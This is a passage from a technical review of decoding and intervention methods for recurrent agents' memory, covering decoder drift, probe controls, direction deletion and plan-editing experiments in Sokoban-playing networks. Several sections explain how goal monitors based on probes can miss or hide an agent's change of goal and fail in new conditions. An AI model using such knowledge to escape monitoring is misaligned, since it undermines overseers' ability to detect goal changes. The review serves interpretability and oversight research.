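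A third remedy uses only the distances between the activity patterns for different conditions. Rotation changes the patterns but not these distances. Suppose an agent has three possible goals, and in the old version the patterns for A and B are 1 unit apart, B and C 2 units, and A and C 3 units. If the new version has three clusters of hidden states with the same distances, researchers can tell which cluster belongs to which goal without any new labels. The method fails if the arrangement is symmetrical. With two goals, swapping the labels always fits equally well, and with four goals at the corners of a square, 8 of the 24 possible labellings fit equally well.

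Some evidence suggests that distances between activity patterns drift less than directions do. In an image-classifying network, Si and Qin found that the similarities among images were much more stable than the activity patterns for individual images. They did not test this in the recurrent network. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* describes how CA1 maps of one environment can come to differ over time as much as maps of different environments do, while the code for context persists.

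But the distances between hidden patterns can change even when behaviour is stable. Braun and colleagues proved that the task fixes the similarities between these patterns only for certain solutions, such as those with the smallest possible weights. Other solutions produce the same outputs on the training data with almost any arrangement of patterns, and in the team's simulations the similarities fluctuated unpredictably as the weights drifted. Requiring networks to tolerate noise in their weights favoured solutions with fixed similarities, but requiring them to tolerate noisy inputs was not enough. Comparing distances may therefore work better for agents whose training keeps the weights small, though this needs to be checked.

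Designers could also try to prevent drift. Si and Qin penalized changes in an image network's hidden activity for the first task while it learned others. The activity drifted less and the network still performed well on the first task, but it was less accurate on the new ones. Using such a penalty to keep an agent's memory decodable could make the agent worse at learning, at least if the penalty is strong.

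### When refitting hides a change of goal

All these remedies assume that the new code means the same thing as the old one, which can be false. In the rotation example, suppose the agent goes north when the first coordinate of its hidden state is positive, and further training rotates the code by 90°, so that the state becomes (−s, g). If the policy has also changed and now uses the second coordinate, the agent still follows g, and only the code has drifted. If the policy still uses the first coordinate, the agent now follows −s.

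The hidden states are identical in the two cases for the same inputs, so no decoder fitted to them could show which agent still pursues its original goal. The old decoder fails in both cases, and a refitted decoder scores 1 in both. The agents' behaviour would show the difference here, because g and s are independent and an agent that follows −s will often go the wrong way.

A change of goal is much harder to notice if the two goals usually coincide, as when a key always lies beside a door. If an agent trained to fetch the key switched to seeking the door after more training, it would still walk to the same place and earn the same reward, and a refitted decoder for the key's location would score as well as before. Even if researchers moved the key away from the door, they might still be able to decode the key's location from the agent's memory, because an agent can remember where something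 is without going there.

Refitting a decoder can hide a change in the agent's goal, because the decoder is trained to predict the goal that the researchers assigned, whether or not the agent still pursues it. Alignment can also hide the change, since it matches episodes with the same assigned goal. A partial safeguard is to leave some goals out when fitting the alignment, then test the old decoder on those goals. If it predicts them accurately, the goal code has probably moved together with the rest of the hidden state, but the agent's policy may still use that code differently than before.

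Researchers therefore need to test behaviour in every version of the agent that they decode, using episodes in which the possible goals are in different places. Brown and Young's method of offering an agent pairs of objects would work for this. The agent's choices, together with the two decoding scores, narrow down the possible explanations.

| Old decoder | Refitted decoder | Choices when the goals are apart | Likely explanation |
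|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Unchanged | The code has drifted |
| Fails | Works | Changed | The agent still stores the assigned goal but may pursue another |
| Works | Works | Changed | The code is stable, but the policy uses it differently |
| Fails | Fails | Unchanged | The new format is not linear, or the choices never depended on the variable |
| Fails | Fails | Changed | The agent may have forgotten the goal |

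The old decoder is worth keeping even after it becomes inaccurate. If researchers replace it at every stage of the agent's training and report only the new decoders' scores, those scores can be the same for an agent that has changed its goal as for one that hasn't changed at all.

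## Why successful decoding does not show use

Researchers fit a decoder to hidden states and labels, without involving the part of the network that chooses actions. The decoder's score would be the same if the policy ignored the decoded variable, so a refitted decoder can score perfectly on an agent that has changed its goal. An agent causally uses the decoded information only if its behaviour depends on that information in the way the decoder's label suggests.

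### Decoding information the agent does not use

A decoded variable may be a by-product of the input, because a hidden state retains much of what the network has received, including information the task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could decode properties such as verb tense from sentence-reading networks about equally well whether or not the network's task required them.

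Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar case in networks that complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, the network must find the latest unmatched opening bracket, but it does not need to know how many are open. Probes could decode that number, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, yet deleting the decoded directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when attention to a random position was blocked. The number of open brackets is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so any network that roughly counts its inputs will contain it. The network may still use this information, however, because other interventions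 suggested that the same directions help determine where it attends.

A decodable variable may also just correlate with the one the agent uses. Suppose an agent heads home once its hunger passes a threshold, and its hunger rises at the same rate in every episode. A decoder for elapsed time will be accurate, and its output will predict when the agent turns back. Researchers could tell that the agent relies on hunger rather than time only from an episode in which the two don't rise together, such as one where they feed the agent halfway through.

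Sometimes the decoder itself computes the variable, as when ridge regression obtains the displacement from agent to goal by subtracting one stored position from the other. A linear classifier could also compute the rewarded arm in the plus maze from separate units for the rule and the starting arm, even if the agent's network never combines them.

An auxiliary objective can also put a variable into memory, as the position objective did in ForageWorld. That objective trains the network to make position readable from memory, but it does not require the weights that determine actions to use the position information.

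### Two copies of one signal

Even when the agent does use the variable, the policy may read a different copy from the one the decoder finds. Suppose the goal g is equally often +1 for north and −1 for south, so its variance is 1. Two hidden units carry it:

h₁ = g + n₁ and h₂ = g + n₂.

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.01 and 1. Since hidden units have no random noise, these terms stand for variation unrelated to the goal, such as differences in the agent's route. The agent goes north when h₂ is positive and south when it is negative, regardless of h₁.

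The weights of the best linear decoder satisfy

1.01 w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 2 w₂ = 1.

The coefficients 1.01 and 2 on the left are the variances of the two units, and the other coefficients, both 1, are their covariance. The values on the right are the units' covariances with the goal. The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.98 and w₂ ≈ 0.01, so the decoder explains 99 per cent of the variance in the goal while relying almost entirely on the first unit, which the agent does not use.

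| Change to the hidden state | R², original decoder | R², refitted decoder | Agent goes the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 84% |
| h₁ set to zero | 0.02 | 0.50 | 84% |
| h₂ set to zero | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |

Deleting h₁ ruins the decoder but changes none of the agent's choices. Deleting h₂ hardly affects the decoder, but the agent's choices no longer depend on the goal. As with the rotated code, the damage from deleting h₁ looks smaller if the decoder uses only the sign of its output. Its accuracy then falls from nearly 100 to 84 per cent.

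With both units intact, the decoder also identifies the goal in the 16 per cent of episodes in which the agent goes the wrong way. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why this should be no surprise. If a network computes action scores S from its hidden state h, and picks the action a with the highest score, then for any variable Z

H(Z | h) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | a),

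where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. Suppose "north" always scores 5, while "south" scores 1 or 2 depending on the cue. The agent always goes north, yet anyone who sees the score for "south" knows the cue. The variable is then decodable even from the agent's action scores, without affecting what it does.

A decoder's weights are a poor guide to which units carry the information, let alone which ones the agent uses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a decoder may select one of two equally informative channels and neglect the other, and may give a large weight to a channel with no information about the variable. For example, if one unit carries the sum of the goal and the agent's position, and another carries only the position, the best decoder of the goal subtracts the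 second from the first. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of goal coding would wrongly count the position unit.

### A failed decoder does not show absence

Conversely, a low decoding score does not show that the agent lacks the information. Suppose a network stores the goal g in two units as (s, sg), where s is +1 or −1 at random and independent of the goal. No weighted sum of the two units correlates with g, so a linear decoder scores at chance. Multiplying the units gives g exactly, and a policy with a hidden layer could learn to do this.

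*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, yet replacing that activity changed the network's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the corresponding activity, but replacing it no longer changed the answer.

Decoding has failed in similar ways on brain data. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a study of face-responsive regions in the macaque brain. Researchers could not decode a face's identity from brain scans of the anterior regions, although single-neuron recordings show that these regions represent identity strongly. Reading an agent's hidden state avoids the problem of coarse measurement, but a decoder can still miss information encoded in a format it cannot read.

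### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for whether a decoder, or probe, learns the task itself instead of reading out information already in the representation. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

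| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good on the real task, but the large neural network probe can memorise almost any labelling, so its score is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. A linear probe's accuracy was 96.3 per cent on an untrained network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 and 31.4 respectively. The probe on the untrained network probably relied more on recognising individual words than the probe on ELMo did.

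The test also applies to agents if the same situations recur. Suppose an agent trains in 20 mazes, each with its own goal. Researchers could assign each maze a random goal label, keep it for every episode in that maze, and refit the decoder. If the decoder does as well with the random labels as with the real ones, it may only be identifying the maze and mapping it to a label.

A control that uses random labels has to be designed around the shortcut that researchers want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes that predict success from a language model's hidden states at various positions in its reasoning. Success was more likely at some positions, so a probe could score well just by inferring the position. One control gave every position a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the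 same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control. A probe fitted to an agent's hidden states could use the time step within an episode in the same way, and shuffling labels among states from the same time step would expose this.

Critics have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it is a different kind of problem from the real task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and a difference in selectivity between two networks could come from either.

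The main limitation is that high selectivity is evidence of encoding, not of use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. In the two-unit example, the decoder would be highly selective because its two weights can memorise almost nothing, but it reads a unit that the agent ignores.

### Removing the variable

Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activity of the language model BERT and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt word prediction.

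The simplest way to remove a variable is to delete the direction a linear decoder has found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h·w) w.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that deleting one direction from a network's activations rarely removes the information a probe decodes. Jiang trained transformers, Mamba models, LSTMs and GRUs on tasks that require tracking a state, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. After one direction was deleted, a newly fitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained networks. The size of any performance loss after the deletion therefore could not show whether the network needed the variable.

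Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which deletes a direction, fits a new probe, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. He stopped after deleting 100 of the 128 dimensions if a probe still beat chance. On the odd-or-even task and another that involves combining permutations, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9 per cent of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the full set removed between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9 per cent, so the number of dimensions deleted does not by itself explain the loss.

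Deleting 100 directions from the LSTMs on the odd-or-even task removed 96.5 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, but a new probe still scored 0.86 on average. Some of the information remained, in a place or format the rest of the network could not use. The experiment is good evidence that the networks needed the deleted directions, but not that their performance fell because the variable was gone. In one Mamba network, by contrast, a new probe scored at chance after 23 deletions, but the network still performed as well as before, presumably by using a nonlinear trace that the probe could not read.

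In the two-unit example, refitting the decoder after deleting h₁ would show that a copy of the goal signal remains, since the new decoder still explains half the variance. Deleting h₂ as well would reduce the agent to guessing. Researchers could then correctly conclude that the agent needs the goal signal, but they would not learn which copy it uses unless they also tested each unit separately.

Removing a variable from the agent's memory is also no better than decoding it for telling apart variables that always coincide, such as the goal and the turn in a T-maze, because removing one removes the other.

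### The same debate in neuroscience

Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the principle is false, although its rationale is reasonable. A single neuron can roughly compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so a downstream neuron could extract any variable that a linear decoder can. They object that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between conditions, including differences the brain does not use.

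In one example, decoders used brain scans to identify the direction of visual motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65 per cent from area MT. Yet MT specialises in motion, and most of its neurons encode direction, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that the primary visual cortex is the more specialised for motion. Comparing an agent's layers this way could lead to the same mistake.

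Linking the decoder to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues do not think it is enough to show use. In one experiment, researchers could decode an object's category from the lateral occipital cortex only when people answered correctly, but from earlier visual areas regardless of the answer. This suggests that people used the information in the lateral occipital cortex, but a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being its source. The same objection applies to the theta sweeps in the honeycomb maze, which pointed more accurately at the goal before correct choices.

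Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept much of this criticism. They define a representation by its function of conveying information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. They say decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation", but is still a good test of whether a region contains particular information in a particular format. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats neural decoders and machine-learning probes as the same method, and in both cases the decoded information may play no causal role.

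Researchers who study agents have the advantage of being able to inspect every connection. If the policy computes action scores as a weighted sum of hidden units, a unit with zero output weights cannot affect the current action. In a recurrent agent, it can still affect later actions through the hidden state update, so the output weights alone do not show whether the agent uses the unit.

### A microprocessor as a test case

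Complete access to a system does not guarantee that these methods will explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari games. Engineers fully understand this chip, so they could check their findings against how it actually works. They recorded all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three games, treating each game as a behaviour.

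Jonas and Kording found that a few of the chip's transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of those they examined was directly related to it. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. The chip depends on these signals, but finding them in the activity revealed little about how it processes information.

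Lesions were misleading too. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which some games happened to need during start-up, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". A lesion can show that a component is necessary for a behaviour without revealing what the component does. Jonas and Kording note that the lesions would have been more informative with simpler behaviours that isolate a single computation.

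Chips, brains and agents' networks differ from one another. An agent's network learns its connections instead of following an engineer's plan, and it often spreads information over many units, so losing one usually matters less than it would in a chip. But the chip, like an agent, is deterministic, and researchers can record everything in it. The methods still produced attractive but misleading results.

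### Spatial tuning without navigation

Even networks that have never learned to navigate can show place-like tuning. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* describes an experiment in which networks designed to recognise objects in photographs processed views of a virtual room from many positions and directions. Many units met standard criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, and linear decoders could read the viewer's position from the networks. Both results also held in untrained networks. The decoders still worked after the units with the strongest spatial tuning were removed.

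The researchers argue that such cell types are inevitable in complex networks and superfluous for spatial cognition. In their published reviews, the reviewers thought this claim was too strong. Most of the tuned units also depended on the direction of view, unlike many place cells, and probably responded to particular views of the walls. Place cells and head-direction cells in rodents keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network would have no input. The analysis did not include grid cells. The networks never had to navigate, so removing units tested only whether a decoder could still find the position, not whether an animal or agent could still navigate. In Banino and colleagues' agent, by contrast, silencing grid-like units reduced performance.

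In their reply, the researchers describe their networks as a null model, a baseline that a claim about special cells should have to beat. The experiment is persuasive on this reading, and it makes the comparison with an untrained network especially important for agents with cameras. Another check is to blank the agent's view for a while and see whether its position can still be decoded.

*Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) describes a network trained on visual input without rewards or position labels. The network learned to extract features that change slowly over time, then to represent them with few active units. How the simulated animal moved alone determined whether the network developed place cells, head-direction cells or cells that respond to a particular view. Two agents that move differently could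 therefore develop different types of units, even if neither used them to navigate.

### What decoding is still good for

A decoder can make useful predictions without identifying a cause. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that accumulate long histories of their work. They fitted linear probes to the hidden state just before each action to predict whether the agent should compress its history or recall something from it. The probes' AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. Predictions from simple facts such as the length of the history scored 0.758 and 0.549. A controller that used probes to decide when to compress greatly reduced the amount of text the agent had to process while keeping its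 performance competitive. The controller only needs the probes to predict accurately, and the researchers call their claims "predictive rather than causal".

Monitoring an agent's goal works on the same principle, but it is reliable only while the correlation lasts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, fitted a probe to a language model's last layer to identify what an action affects and after what delay. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.958 under the original conditions to 0.583 after the delays changed. A monitor that works in familiar conditions may therefore fail in new ones, where an agent is most likely to do something unexpected.

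The choice of training labels also matters. In the two-unit example, a monitor fitted to the assigned goal would use h₁ and output "north" with confidence in episodes when the agent was about to go south. A logistic regression fitted to the agent's actual choices would use h₂ instead, because the sign of h₂ determines the choice. A monitor meant to warn of misbehaviour should therefore be trained on episodes in which the agent does something its designers did not intend.

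Decoders can also narrow the search for places to intervene, although the most decodable place is often not the best one. In a pretrained transformer that Jiang fine-tuned to track bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into many simpler features of the model's activity. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers. They identified substantially more of the features that did by considering how the features were activated as well as their alignment with the probe. They still had to delete features to find out which ones mattered, but the probe shortened the list to test.

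## Intervention experiments on recurrent agents

In an intervention experiment, researchers change an agent's hidden state to see how its behaviour responds. They can delete information to test whether the agent needs it, or write in a different value to test whether the agent acts on it. In the experiments that have gone furthest, researchers changed the planned routes of agents playing the puzzle game Sokoban and traced how the agents' networks build those routes. Rewriting a remembered goal takes a different experiment, because a goal is distinct from the route planned to reach it.

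### What each kind of intervention can show

The simplest interventions remove either individual units, as when Banino and colleagues silenced grid-like units, or a direction in the hidden state. Both test only whether what they remove is necessary for the agent's performance, and a remaining copy of the same information can hide the effect.

Replacing the whole hidden state tests whether the new contents are sufficient to produce a behaviour. The memory transplant between blind navigation agents was such a test. The whole state contains the agent's position, recent past and next action as well as any goal, so the transplant's success cannot be attributed to any one of them.

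Writing in a different value combines precision with a test of sufficiency. Suppose an agent heads north in one episode and south in another, with hidden states h_N and h_S. An interchange intervention copies only part of the second state into the first:

ĥ = h_N + P(h_S − h_N),

where P projects onto the directions thought to hold the goal. If the agent now goes south, the contents of those directions were enough to redirect it. In the earlier example of two units that both carry the goal, swapping the unit that the policy reads would redirect the agent, while swapping the one that the decoder relies on would do nothing.

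The effect should also be specific. An agent redirected to the south should still avoid walls and stop when it arrives. Equally large changes to its memory along other directions in state space should not send it south, and copying memory from an episode with the same goal should not change its behavior.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe distributed alignment search, which trains the projection P until swaps produce the predicted behaviour. They cite earlier work showing that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose, for example, that unit 1 carries the goal (+1 for north, −1 for south) but has no effect on the agent's action. Unit 2 is always 0, and unit 3 also carries the goal. The agent goes north if u₃ + 2u₂ is positive and south if it is negative. The units are (1, 0, 1) in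 a north episode and (−1, 0, −1) in a south episode. Swapping in the south state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) turns the north state into (0, −1, 1). The sum is now −1, so the agent goes south, although neither edited unit normally influences its choice.

### States the network never visits

The last example worked by giving unit 2 a value it never takes in normal operation. Grant and colleagues show that the risk of creating unnatural states like this is hard to avoid. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can produce a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. They tested three common intervention methods on language models, and all three moved the activity away from its natural distribution.

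Such a state can activate a pathway that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, whose summed activity is positive for class A and zero for class B. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. They then added the average difference between the classes to an input from class B. The sum rose to 0.5, so the network classified the input as A, but the third unit contributed all of that activity. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the edit had recreated the network's usual way of recognising class A. The edit can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the network, it produced a third classification once a separate context signal exceeded 0.75, whereas the signal would normally have had to reach 1.

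Some departures are harmless because they don't affect the computations of later layers. But in a recurrent agent, a change that doesn't affect the current action can still affect later ones through the hidden state update. The update can also erase an edit. Li, Wu and colleagues introduced disturbances that shrank in trained agents, so an edit may fail because the network corrected it within a few steps, even if the agent uses the variable.

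Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states and repeating the test in different contexts. They also trained interventions to stay close to averages of natural states with the desired values, which reduced this distance without making the edits less effective. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check in the language model Gemma 3. The edited activity had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original, and its length was 0.91 to 1.10 times the original length. The middle 90 per cent of natural pairs had similarities of 0.997 to 1 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11, so the lengths were ordinary, but a similarity just above 0.99 would be unusual. The paper's control is more convincing, because editing the next position in the text moved the activity about as far but had a markedly different effect on the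 model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original edit's effect.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these experiments use a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM with a memory laid out like the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, one per channel, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The DRC has three such layers, each with 32 channels, and makes three passes through all of them per move, called ticks. Researchers train the agent on reward alone, without an explicit model of the game.

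Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fitted two kinds of linear probe to this memory. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". The labels came from the agent's later actions.

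A probe that read only the 32 numbers at one square did almost as well as one that read the surrounding 3 × 3 patch, so the memory holds this information square by square. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks.

The probes far outperformed others that read the raw observation, but this baseline is weak. The observation probes received at most nine squares as input, while the memory at each square can contain information from all over the board. The whole board is visible at every step, so a good solver could work out the same arrows without any information about this agent. The probe results therefore show that the network has computed much of a solution, but an intervention is needed to show that the agent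 follows it.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. To change this, they used the vector w that a probe had learned for a category, and added it to the memory g at a square:

g′ = g + w.

Each intervention added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction on the first square of the long route. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used random vectors of similar size.

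| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because any edit that disrupts the short route leaves the long one as the obvious alternative. The difference between the columns is therefore a better measure of the effect than the success rate alone. It is largest for boxes in the third layer, at 76.5 percentage points. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, each used in eight orientations.

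The edits changed the decoded plan as well as the behaviour. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded the long route after four steps. The "never" predictions on the short route are trivial, since the edit added the probe's own vector there. But the researchers had edited only the first square of the long route, so the network must have filled in the rest. This is good evidence that the agent computes its route from this memory.

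Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raised a probe's output to a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's weight vector. For directions, they also set the outputs for the alternatives to zero. If α was too low, the edit often had no effect, and if it was too high, the agent could start to act randomly. They scored the probes' predictions with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most true cases and makes few false predictions.

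| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column counts a success if any of three alternative edits worked. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. However, if the three edits succeeded independently at the average rates, at least one would work in about 87, 20, 16 and 13 per cent of cases, which is close to the reported scores. The scores therefore add little evidence that stuck boxes explain the failures.

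The probe for the next target comes closest to decoding a subgoal, but edits based on it almost never worked. The agent may not choose targets this way, or the probe may have found the wrong directions. The edits also changed memory only at the square being edited, so memory elsewhere on the board still supported the original plan.

When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan. In one nearly empty level, it followed the edited pushes for four steps and then took a shorter route. This is sensible in a game where the board is always visible, but it means the edits did not give the agent a lasting new intention.

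### Does the plan depend on memory?

Because the board is visible, the agent may not need to remember its plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network without recurrence on the same game, which means it must compute its plan afresh at every step. A probe could still predict its box pushes with an F1 of 84.5 per cent, nearly as well as for the DRC, though the test levels were different. Decoding a plan from an agent in this task is therefore not evidence that the agent remembers it.

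The recurrent agent seems to benefit from carrying its plan forward. Six extra steps of thinking time at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without them, the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box. During these circles, the F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes.

To test whether the agent circled to gain time, the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, which eliminated about 75 per cent of the early circles. They also replaced individual circles with the same number of steps standing still, and the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Since the observation did not change while the agent stood still, any progress during those steps had to be in its hidden state.

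### From a probe to a mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the plan in individual channels of the DRC, without a probe. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. Most of these are active on squares where the agent will later move, or push a box, in a particular direction. For example, a "box-right" channel is active wherever a box will go right.

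They first tested whether the agent needed the information these channels carried from one step to the next. They erased each channel's previous value and let the network recompute the channel without it. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence that the agent's plan depends on its memory.

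Editing the channels also changed the agent's next action. Any of the alternative actions again counted as a success. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe, and edits to the agent channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent. The earlier probe for the agent's moves had evidently put weight on channels that only correlated with the agent's route. Its weak results therefore did not show that the agent ignored its planned moves, and the same may be true of the probe for the next target. Edits to the four channels that pass the next action to the output succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time, but the network has already selected the action by that point.

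The weights between path channels show how the plan grows. A simplified version of the update for the box-right channel, along a single row of squares, is

r_new(x) = F[r(x) + a·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1) + e(x)],

where r(x) is the activity at square x and F keeps it within limits. The term with a extends a route forwards from a box, and the term with b extends it backwards from a target. The researchers call the weights that do this plan-extension kernels. The last term, e(x), comes mainly from the observation. It starts routes near boxes and targets, and is negative at obstacles. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

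Negative activity spreads along a route just as positive activity does. If a route runs into a wall, the negative activity there weakens the activity on the squares leading up to it, and another route can take over. To test this, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found cases in 512 levels where part of a plan had collapsed next to a square with negative activity, and made that activity positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that represent distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent for channels that represent imminent moves, where competition between directions can also suppress a route.

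Channels for different directions compete because the weights between them are negative. When two routes for a box were equally good, a slight advantage for one grew until only that route remained active. After the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The separate channels for distant moves also let the network represent plans in which two boxes cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first has happened, and then transfers it to a short-term one.

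The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to fix some of the network's failures. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded before they reached their targets. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the agent solve one family of winding levels up to 25 × 25 in size, instead of 15 × 15. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic. Path channels, plan-extension kernels and competition between directions also appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

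### What remains unclear about search

These experiments show that the agent forms a plan and uses it. Whether it also searches depends partly on how search is defined. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance between the agent's planning and bidirectional search, in which routes grow from both boxes and targets. Later analysis of the kernels confirmed this pattern, but an agent can grow routes this way without comparing their values.

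Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, as they define search. A probe could read the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly from the whole hidden state, but this could come from counting the squares on the planned route. They found no separate value estimates for competing plans. The thinking time a level needed also did not track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined, though a search using different heuristics could explain this mismatch.

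To test how the agent chooses between routes, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also wrote two unfinished routes for one box into the agent's starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the agent chose the longer one, although it loses 0.1 points per step. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the agent chose the shorter one. The agent seems to prefer the route that connects first or most strongly. On an ordinary board, this is usually the shortest route, because routes grow by a fixed amount per update.

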